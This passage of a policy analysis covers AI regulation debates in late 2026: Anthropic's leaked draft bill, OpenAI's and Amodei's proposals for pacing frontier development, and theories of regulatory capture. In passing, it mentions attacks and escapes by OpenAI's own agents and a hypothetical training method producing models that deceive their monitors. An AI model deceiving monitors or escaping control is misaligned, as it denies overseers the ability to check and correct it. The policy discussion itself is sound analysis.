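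Anthropic's position had shifted somewhat since 2024, when it objected to letting California's Attorney General seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Its draft proposed giving a federal department a similar power. The draft would also have allowed a judge to suspend a model's use, while Amodei's June essay had asked only for a veto over releases.

The draft's rules for evaluators, however, were weaker than those Amodei had proposed in his essay. He had wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private tester. Quartz (2026) likewise reported that the June framework called for a "qualified" independent evaluator. Under the draft, only the evaluators themselves would have vouched for their qualifications.

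### Calder's model goes to court

Suppose the draft is law and Calder plans to release its model on 1 June. Its evaluator finishes testing on 20 May and finds that the model breaks into well-defended networks in 60% of attempts.

The evaluator first has to decide whether the risk is imminent. The model could do serious damage, but nobody is known to be planning an attack with it. If the evaluator decides the danger is real but not imminent, it does not have to report within 72 hours, and Commerce may not hear of the result before the launch. Calder also chose the evaluator and might choose another one next time.

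If the evaluator does report, it must do so by 23 May, which leaves Commerce nine days to prepare and win a case before the launch. Its experts estimate that criminals would use the model for 40 attacks costing $20 million each, a total of $800 million, which is below the threshold. Sixty attacks would cost $1.2 billion, but under California's law, only damage from a single incident counts. If the judge reads the federal threshold the same way, no number of $20 million attacks would reach it.

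Commerce could instead argue that there is a 10% chance of a single attack on a power grid causing $5 billion in damage. This passes the damage threshold, but the judge must still decide whether a 10% chance of an attack at an unknown date is "imminent". The judge must also consider that a three-month delay would cost Calder, say, $200 million in sales. The expected damage from the attack is larger, at $500 million. A sensible judge would probably weigh that too, but the draft does not require it.

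If the judge has not ruled by 1 June, Calder can release the model. A state attorney general could not ask a state court to block the release on the same grounds.

The attack on Hugging Face might not have met the test either. Politico observed that none of the incidents reported that summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a much worse incident was about to follow.

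### The critics' case

Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The table sets both beside the accord.

| Measure | Who checks the model | Who could stop it | Effect on state frontier laws | How far it had got by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, its board and an outside auditor | The company | None | Signed, but with no legal force |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside auditors | The federal government, at deployment | Displaces many of them | Introduced in the House |
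| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Displaces many of them and bars state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Shown privately to congressional offices |

Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The lack of licensing is a serious flaw, because Commerce's case would probably depend on what the evaluator had seen inside the company, and an evaluator with low standards could leave the government without the evidence it needed.

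Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He also thought it would probably make an order against a dangerous model harder to obtain than under existing law. The draft would have created one new route to an order and closed several others. Most of the routes it would have closed had hardly been tried, so it is difficult to know how much protection they offered. The June order showed, however, that the government could already act within days.

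Hashim criticised the draft as too rigid. It would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, and it would have removed much of the states' power to act, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. A law that only Congress can update is poorly suited to the forecast by Anthropic's own co-founder Jack Clark that AI might be fully able to improve itself by the following year. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

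The draft looked worse because Anthropic was still circulating it after most of the summer's incidents had become public, whereas Obernolte and Trahan had written their stronger bill before then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a draft bill sets the starting point for negotiation, even if its author would accept something stronger. A weaker proposal from the company best known for demanding regulation could make the FRONTIER Act look extreme.

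### Anthropic promises revisions

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He said the company had put its June framework into legal language because lawmakers wanted to know how it would look as a bill, and that it had shared the draft with a few offices. Amodei's September proposals for pacing were too new to include.

Cimino made his largest concession on preemption. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He maintained that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. But some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit the states, so Anthropic thought it had to address their concerns.

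He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds. He defended requiring a court's involvement in blocking a model but agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never block one. He compared the procedure to emergency action over workplace safety or dangerous chemicals, and said it would not replace export controls.

This last point is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspension by any other department or officer. Either the draft would have left export controls in place, and Commerce could have bypassed the court by repeating its June order, or it would not have, and Cimino was wrong about what the draft would have changed. Anthropic would need to make clear in any revised text whether the court is the government's only way to stop a model.

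Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety, where a mistake does not threaten a permanent loss of human control. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first, then quickly defend the decision in court. In his view, the government had already taken down Fable 5, but without a proper procedure, and had damaged the reliability of American technology.

On 29 October Anthropic moved further from the leaked draft, telling Governor Newsom in a letter that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Amodei had worried about a similar power in SB 1047 two years earlier. The draft, which leaked less than two weeks before the letter, would not have let a California court suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

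### Amodei had not read the draft

Bullock argued that Anthropic's leaders talked sensibly about safety laws but that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered the criticism on 7 December in a long post on X. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, published a full translation of the post.

Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text to look like a complete bill and making its preemption language too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported his view that the team had gone beyond its intended task. He admitted that he had not read the text, saying it was never a major effort to pass a law. For SB 1047, by contrast, he had sketched alternative versions of the bill, written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the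 governor. He said that for a real attempt at federal legislation he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

His admission makes the draft weaker evidence of his own intentions, though the draft is still good evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff were willing to offer Congress. The admission is also hard to reconcile with the company's October statement, in which a spokesperson presented the draft's contents as policies Congress should act on. Amodei said the text was meant to match his June essay exactly, but he could not have checked this without reading the draft, and the provision on evaluators did not match.

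He argued that the draft was a small part of Anthropic's policy work. The company had pressed for bills stronger than SB 53 in five states, including Florida and Massachusetts, and he believed it had played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. This record counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also makes the draft harder to explain, because the draft would have displaced Illinois's SB 315, among other laws. Amodei now said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

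The post drew almost 1.9 million views and criticism, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Some users asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and accused him of trying to control who could build AI. The safety advocates had complained that Anthropic's draft was too weak, but these users worried that its rules would be too strict for its open-source competitors.

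### Protection against an arbitrary government

Amodei also defended the use of courts on its merits. He argued that an agency with arbitrary power over releases may approve models too easily because it does not have to follow a rigorous process. Having to justify each decision to a judge would make the agency more careful and, in practice, stricter, so a procedure that looks lenient could stop more of the dangerous models.

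The June order supports half of this argument. Officials with broad discretion acted hastily and on grounds that Amodei called vague, but they were not too lenient. A government can also be required to justify its decision to a judge afterward without needing the judge's permission first. The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model under those conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei used as a template in June, can refuse to certify an aircraft without a judge's approval.

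Fear of the administration probably explains much of the draft. Hashim called it the work of a company trying to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. After the March ban and the June order, Anthropic had good reason to want a neutral judge, a narrow list of risks and a bar on action by other agencies. The same fear could even justify self-certified evaluators, since a hostile Commerce Department might refuse to license an evaluator it disliked.

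It does not explain why Anthropic would also have limited the powers of state legislatures and courts, which had not imposed the ban or the export controls. Cimino's political explanation fits that part better, because some members of Congress wanted limits on the states in return for their votes. Commercial interest also fits, since a company that sells nationwide benefits when fewer authorities can suspend its models.

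A short emergency block would have protected Anthropic from an arbitrary government while sacrificing less safety. Suppose Commerce could suspend Calder's model for 14 days, with the suspension then lapsing unless a judge extended it. If Commerce acted on 24 May and the judge found no good case for an extension, Calder could launch on 7 June, six days late. If Commerce was right, the public would not have had access to the model while the court decided.

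## November and December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic propose limits on the pace of development

On 30 November 2026, about six weeks after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits on AI development. Altman and Brockman asked rival companies to agree on a limit to how capable AI may become. Amodei asked Congress for a law that could stop training as well as releases, and described what Anthropic would do in the meantime.

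### OpenAI's evolving limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that companies should keep building more capable AI but limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. They don't think alignment would remove the need for a limit, writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

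Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had outlined a more concrete version on 22 November. He wanted an industry standard that set a first limit on development and a specific achievement that would let companies go beyond it. His example of such an achievement was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Development would halt at the limit until companies met this test. Altman had complained in 2023 that the proposed six-month pause had no test for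 ending it.

Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did not propose a law either. The yearly limit they suggested in 2023 left much the same questions open, but they paired it with an international authority. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, but the November proposal does not give any government the power to stop anything.

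OpenAI argued for shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Anthropic had used this sequencing argument in February. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They named no event that would show control was about to be lost, so nobody can tell when this apparent unilateral commitment would require OpenAI to stop.

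### Who would measure perplexity

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 10 equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. He expected further "transformative capabilities" when loss fell to about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He did not propose that range as the limit.

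A company would normally take this measurement itself, on a model that outsiders do not have, and its method affects the result. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens (pieces of text) than OpenAI's do. Suppose two invented companies, Calder and Dunmore, have models that predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. Calder's model splits the passage into 125 tokens and Dunmore's into 200, so Calder reports a loss of 1.6 per token and Dunmore reports 1.0. If the limit were 1.2, Dunmore would have to stop and Calder could continue. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but both companies would still need to use the same text and testing code.

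On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit:

- It does not register gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.
- A company can change the figure by altering how it trains or tests a model.
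- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan's examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and o3 about 0.902, but o3 scored higher on an index of overall capability, 149 to 137. A limit that barred losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

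This objection is more serious because OpenAI, in its first pause of 2026, halted reinforcement learning, the stage that loss does not measure. Pachocki partly anticipated the problem, because he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan's criticism applies mainly to limits based on perplexity alone.

Kaplan preferred to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures track the dangers more closely but leave more room for judgement. For example, METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Anthropic then removed from the public version most of the evidence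 that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. A regulator would need to see that evidence to enforce a limit based on it.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called his proposal an early outline of possible legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarised its five principles:

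1. **Risk assessment.** A company must assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. It must also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public".
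3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them, as Amodei had proposed in September.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would give government more control over the decision to halt than anything Anthropic had asked for before. In June, Amodei wanted a veto over releases only. Kaplan's data give one reason to go further. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, noted that his charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and a government that could block only releases would have had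 no power over it.

Amodei also departed from the leaked draft. He asked for a "well-defined administrative process" instead of a federal judge's ruling. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions but could let an agency make the decision itself. Testers would need a government licence and could no longer certify themselves. He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes his condition that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agreed with both points.

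The outline may be more generous than an eventual bill because its terms are not yet defined. "Unacceptable risk", for example, could mean a small chance of catastrophe or a large one. Amodei also has to turn the fifth principle into a rule. He saw more promise in blocking models whose capabilities reach certain levels without matching improvements in safety than in limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, preferred the limit on computing power. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that disputed judgements about risk were unavoidable given the state of the science. He still wanted the government to have the power to block training because he thought companies could not be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own.

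| Part of the decision | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Standards that companies agree on | A federal law |
| Trigger | A model reaches an agreed level of capability | A model presents an unacceptable risk, or is significantly more capable than earlier ones |
| Judge | Nobody named | The government, with tests by agencies or licensed organisations |
| Enforcer | Nobody named | The government |
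| Internal training | Included, in Pachocki's version | Included |
| Terms for proceeding | The company shows that it has enough safeguards | The government does not find the risk unacceptable; before the model can help improve later ones, a waiting period must also pass |

On paper, OpenAI's terms for proceeding are stricter. If the evidence about Calder's model were unclear, Calder could not meet OpenAI's threshold because it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. Under Amodei's second principle, the same uncertainty might help Calder, since the government would need grounds to call the risk unacceptable. But only Amodei named somebody who could stop Calder if it went ahead anyway.

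### Sixty days in law and 14 at Anthropic

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic would meanwhile experiment with a 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

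A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose Calder's current model lets its staff work at twice their unaided speed, and a new one would raise that to 2.2 times. In a 60-day wait they do 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 132, and with the new model they can make up the difference in about five and a half days. If the new model would raise their speed to four times the unaided rate, catching up would take 30 days. In general, a wait of *W* days delays progress by *W*(1 − *a*/*b*) days, where *a* is the speed with the old model and *b* the speed with the new one. The rule therefore causes the longest delays when models improve in large jumps, which is also when evaluators most need the time.

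Forecasters have tried to estimate the total effect over many models:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months to the full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |

These are Lifland's median estimates, which he stressed are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. In practice, a company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The paper used the AI Futures Project's own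 model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's result.

In September Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". By these estimates, even the legal version would gain only a few months. It could still be useful if an agency used its power to extend the wait when a model looked dangerous. Anthropic's trial has no outside agency to do that, and the wait ends after 14 days, whatever staff have learned, unless Anthropic chooses to extend it.

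Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the 14-day offer, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public that month. The sequencing argument is another possible explanation, since a legal wait would also bind OpenAI, whereas Anthropic alone bears the burden of its own trial. Either way, Anthropic could promise to wait the full 60 days on the condition that its main rivals did the same.

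### The delayed training run

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

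According to The Straits Times, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. That is a practical benefit, but it is hard to judge how much safer the company became without knowing how serious the problems were. The number of fixes also suggests that Anthropic had been training earlier models on systems with many unrepaired flaws.

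Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. The two views are compatible, because a company can lose customers by releasing a product late even if the delay hardly changes when the technology becomes dangerous.

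The delay is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's two training pauses, which followed attacks or escapes by its agents. It also somewhat weakens Anthropic's claim in February that it made no sense to commit to stopping alone, since the company was now accepting a disadvantage its rivals did not share. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and would decide when to end it. Evaluators had begun working inside the company by then and could tell outsiders whether it kept its word, but they could not make it wait longer.

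### Amodei's conditions for a pause

Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop". In early December he said he would accept a wider pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China.

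Under these conditions, a national regulator could still license testers, enforce waiting periods and block a particular company's model. But it could not order a general halt on Amodei's terms, because no American agency can bind Chinese laboratories. China's government could therefore prevent an American pause just by refusing to take part.

Blocking individual models may be hard to separate from ordering a pause. Suppose the regulator finds that a training method used by Calder, Dunmore and every other American company produces models that deceive their monitors. Under Amodei's second principle, it could block each of those training runs as an unacceptable risk. Together the orders would amount to a national pause, which he would accept only if China joined. A bill based on his principles would need to make clear whether the regulator could issue all of those orders if China had not joined.

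Verification would be difficult too. Earlier proposals used computing power to identify the largest projects, and SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. But 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that, often far less. Inspectors would have to look for smaller training runs than lawmakers once expected. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build trust, but neither country could use it to check what the other is training.

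Lifland agrees that China must eventually take part, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. But he would reverse Amodei's order by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan gives up some of the lead before anyone knows whether a deal is possible, while Amodei's keeps the lead but gives China less evidence that America would stop.

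Amodei proposes to reduce the risk of falling behind by holding China back while American companies slow down. He wants stronger controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to China's remote use of American data centres, and better protection against theft. He also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If these measures worked, an American regulator could impose longer delays without a treaty.

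### Other companies and governments

Shared limits would also need support from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The White House accord commits none of them to a limit on capability. Hassabis's position is probably the closest to Amodei's, given his earlier doubts that one company could slow down alone. Meta's is probably the furthest, since it rejected even the European Union's voluntary code. xAI is harder to place, because Musk has supported stricter rules than his own company's framework contains.

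In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco in favour of pacing AI development, but thought nobody knew what this would mean in practice. He warned that lawmakers might turn to a flawed version if supporters did not work out the details first. The two proposals that followed supplied some of those details. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's ideas.

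Senate Democrats, who were about to take control, said they would make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a bill would become law only if many Republicans voted for it or the president changed his mind. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate on safety.

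Britain was planning a compact on AI through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 could therefore bring together the two governments that matter most to Amodei's conditions. But it has no inspectors or courts, so its members would have to enforce any limit on their own companies, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

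## How well each explanation fits the record

Strategic positioning, the sequencing argument, changed views and distrust of government could each lead a company to ask for oversight while keeping its own halt decisions. They differ in how they expect the company to react when somebody tries to take part of that decision away:

- Strategic positioning predicts support for oversight in general and resistance to specific transfers of power. The company should ask for most when no bill exists. Backing a bill that would let an outsider stop its own models would count against this explanation.
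- The sequencing argument predicts support for any rule that binds all rivals, even a strict one. Opposition to such a rule counts against it, unless the rule misses an important rival, such as a Chinese company.
- Changed views predict shifts that follow new evidence and go in the direction the evidence points. A shift that follows a change of government is more suspicious.
- Distrust of the enforcer predicts support for outside authority combined with courts and narrow grounds. This explanation weakens if the company raises the same objections whoever is in power.

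Google and Meta mostly need none of these explanations, because they rarely asked for an outside body with power over their models.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He expected industries to seek subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices from the state. Some of his examples came from industries that AI executives now cite as models. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American airline routes, had not allowed any new major airline since 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%.

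On this theory, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences in 2023 to keep newcomers out. Stigler also treated tariffs as a kind of entry control. The chip export controls and action against distillation that Anthropic requested would similarly hold back Chinese competitors, but a company that sincerely feared hostile states would request them too.

The theory fits later events less well. A company that wanted licences as a barrier to competitors would have kept asking for them, but by May 2025 both Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith were arguing against prior approval.

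Later writers have softened Stigler's claim. A ProMarket retrospective published 50 years after his article judged that he overclaimed when he wrote that this happens "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which useful safety rules can still favour large companies. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a small innovator relatively more than an established firm, and many smaller American banks disappeared after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010. So a rule's burden on small companies is poor evidence that its supporters do not care about safety.

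In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained how sincere and selfish supporters can want the same rule. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they object to alcohol, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more when the legal shops are shut. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had noticed that businesses sometimes feared losing costly rules he wanted to abolish.

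An AI company can have both kinds of supporter on its staff. An executive who fears a catastrophe and a lobbyist who fears losing sales may both welcome a disclosure law, so the company's support for it reveals little about its motives. They are more likely to disagree about a law that lets an outsider withdraw the company's best product, so the company's response to such a law reveals more.

### How AI companies influence policy

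Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), studied industry influence on American AI policy through 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers presented a list of ways to influence policy, asked which mattered most, and sorted the answers into categories.

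"How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?", a 2024 paper based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, counts industry influence as regulatory capture only when it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

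Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, whereas Stigler described an industry seeking strict rules to exclude rivals. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought companies did not yet have this aim because their products were not profitable. Another thought that billion-dollar training runs already kept newcomers out. The first reason no longer holds, at least for Anthropic, which had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026.

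A former congressional staff member's theory fits later events better. Under this theory, large companies want the law to require what they already do, which spares them new costs and forces competitors to catch up. Yandle cites a medieval precedent in which London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that made all cloth in the kingdom match their standard. Similarly, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that the leading companies had already written.

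Wei and colleagues also wrote that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This is close to what strategic positioning predicts. But one of the two sources they cite is Perrigo's investigation of OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so their statement adds less to the case against OpenAI than it seems to. Because the interviews took place before companies had responded to SB 1047, the study can't show how they react to a bill that includes a power to stop models.

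A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 ways in which companies and governments weaken regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. Altman used versions of the innovation and national-interest arguments in 2025. However, these arguments may be true even if they serve the interests of the people making them, and the study did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

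### The main episodes

The table gives the explanation that best predicted each company's conduct. Where two fit about equally well, it lists both.

| Company and episode | Power that would have moved outside | What the company did | Explanation that predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, European lobbying, 2022–23 | Official checks on general-purpose systems | Sought lighter duties | Positioning |
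| OpenAI, Senate hearing, 2023 | An agency could refuse or revoke licences | Asked for this when no bill existed | Positioning or sequencing |
| OpenAI, SB 1047, 2024 | A court could block a release | Opposed the bill and named no federal equivalent | Positioning |
| OpenAI, Senate hearing, 2025 | Government approval before release | Called it disastrous | Positioning |
| OpenAI, pauses and shelved model, 2026 | None | Stopped its own work | Changed views, in part |
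| OpenAI, shared limits, November 2026 | Unclear, because nobody would enforce them | Proposed them to rivals | Sequencing or positioning |
| Anthropic, Senate hearing, 2023 | Models must pass tests before release | Asked for this when no bill existed | Positioning or sequencing |
| Anthropic, SB 1047, 2024 | A court could block a release before any harm | Objected to this power, then gave the amended bill qualified support | Distrust |
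| Anthropic, proposed ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Any power that a state might take later | Opposed the ban | Sequencing |
| Anthropic, promise to pause, February 2026 | None | Withdrew the promise | Sequencing |
| Anthropic, June essay, 2026 | The government could block a release | Asked for this | Changed views |
| Anthropic, draft bill, 2026 | A federal judge could suspend a model, but states would lose powers | Showed it to congressional offices | Distrust; positioning for the limits on states |
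| Anthropic, five principles, November 2026 | The government could block training, internal use or release | Asked for this | Changed views |
| Microsoft, 2023–25 | Licences, then a court-ordered block | Proposed licences, then opposed SB 1047 and prior approval | Positioning |
| Google, 2023–24 | A general AI regulator, then a court-ordered block | Opposed both | None needed |
| Meta, 2024–25 | A court-ordered block, then closer European scrutiny | Opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code | None needed |
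| xAI (Elon Musk), SB 1047, 2024 | A court could block a release | Musk supported the bill | Sequencing |

The companies' requests in 2023 do little to show which explanation is right, because they gave up almost nothing by asking for a law that nobody had drafted. SB 1047 is a better test because it would have applied to every developer of very large models that did business in California. Under the sequencing argument, companies were waiting only for a rule that bound their rivals, so OpenAI, Google and Microsoft should have supported the bill, but all three opposed it. They could reply that the bill would not have restrained Chinese companies at home, but neither would the American licences that OpenAI and Microsoft had proposed a year earlier.

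Microsoft's record fits strategic positioning at least as well as OpenAI's does. Musk's record fits the sequencing argument, because he supported a duty for everyone while xAI itself promised little. But a single social media post is weak evidence, and he might have reacted differently if the governor had been about to sign the bill.

### OpenAI's reversal and its later appeals

New evidence about danger does not explain Altman's reversal on licensing between 2023 and 2025. He thought AGI was getting closer, which by his earlier reasoning made licensing more urgent.

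The best argument for his sincerity is that competition from China could have made him more afraid of slowing American companies down. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. But he had already named the danger of slowing American companies down in 2023, when he was asking for licences. Competition from China also doesn't explain why he saw no need for NIST to set standards, since measurement standards need not slow anyone down.

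Distrust of the enforcer fits even less well. The government in 2025 was friendlier to the industry than the one in 2023, so this explanation predicts that Altman would have become more willing to accept a regulator. Instead, he became less willing as politicians lost interest in regulation, which is what strategic positioning predicts.

OpenAI's appeals in 2026 differ because they followed attacks by its own agents. A change in views is a good explanation for why its leaders began to favour a slowdown.

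Growing fear of AI explains less well why Altman and Brockman proposed limits in November without the licensing agency Altman had once wanted. Someone who came to fear AI more would usually want at least as much outside control as before, unless they had also lost faith in governments. OpenAI's staff may disagree about outside control, since Pachocki had called for mandatory safety rules in September. The company could remove much of the doubt about its motives by supporting a bill that would let an authority stop its training runs.

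### Anthropic's requests and its draft bill

Anthropic called for compulsory safety tests in 2023, only disclosure in 2024 and 2025, and then a stronger measure, a government veto, in 2026.

*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) describes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei urged governments to "intervene as surgically as possible" and impose the smallest burden that would do the job. Less than five months later, he wanted governments to have the power to block releases. In between, Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous a model's hacking skills could be, so the timing supports the explanation that his views changed. The change was also smaller than it looks, because the veto would cover only four risks and so would still be fairly surgical.

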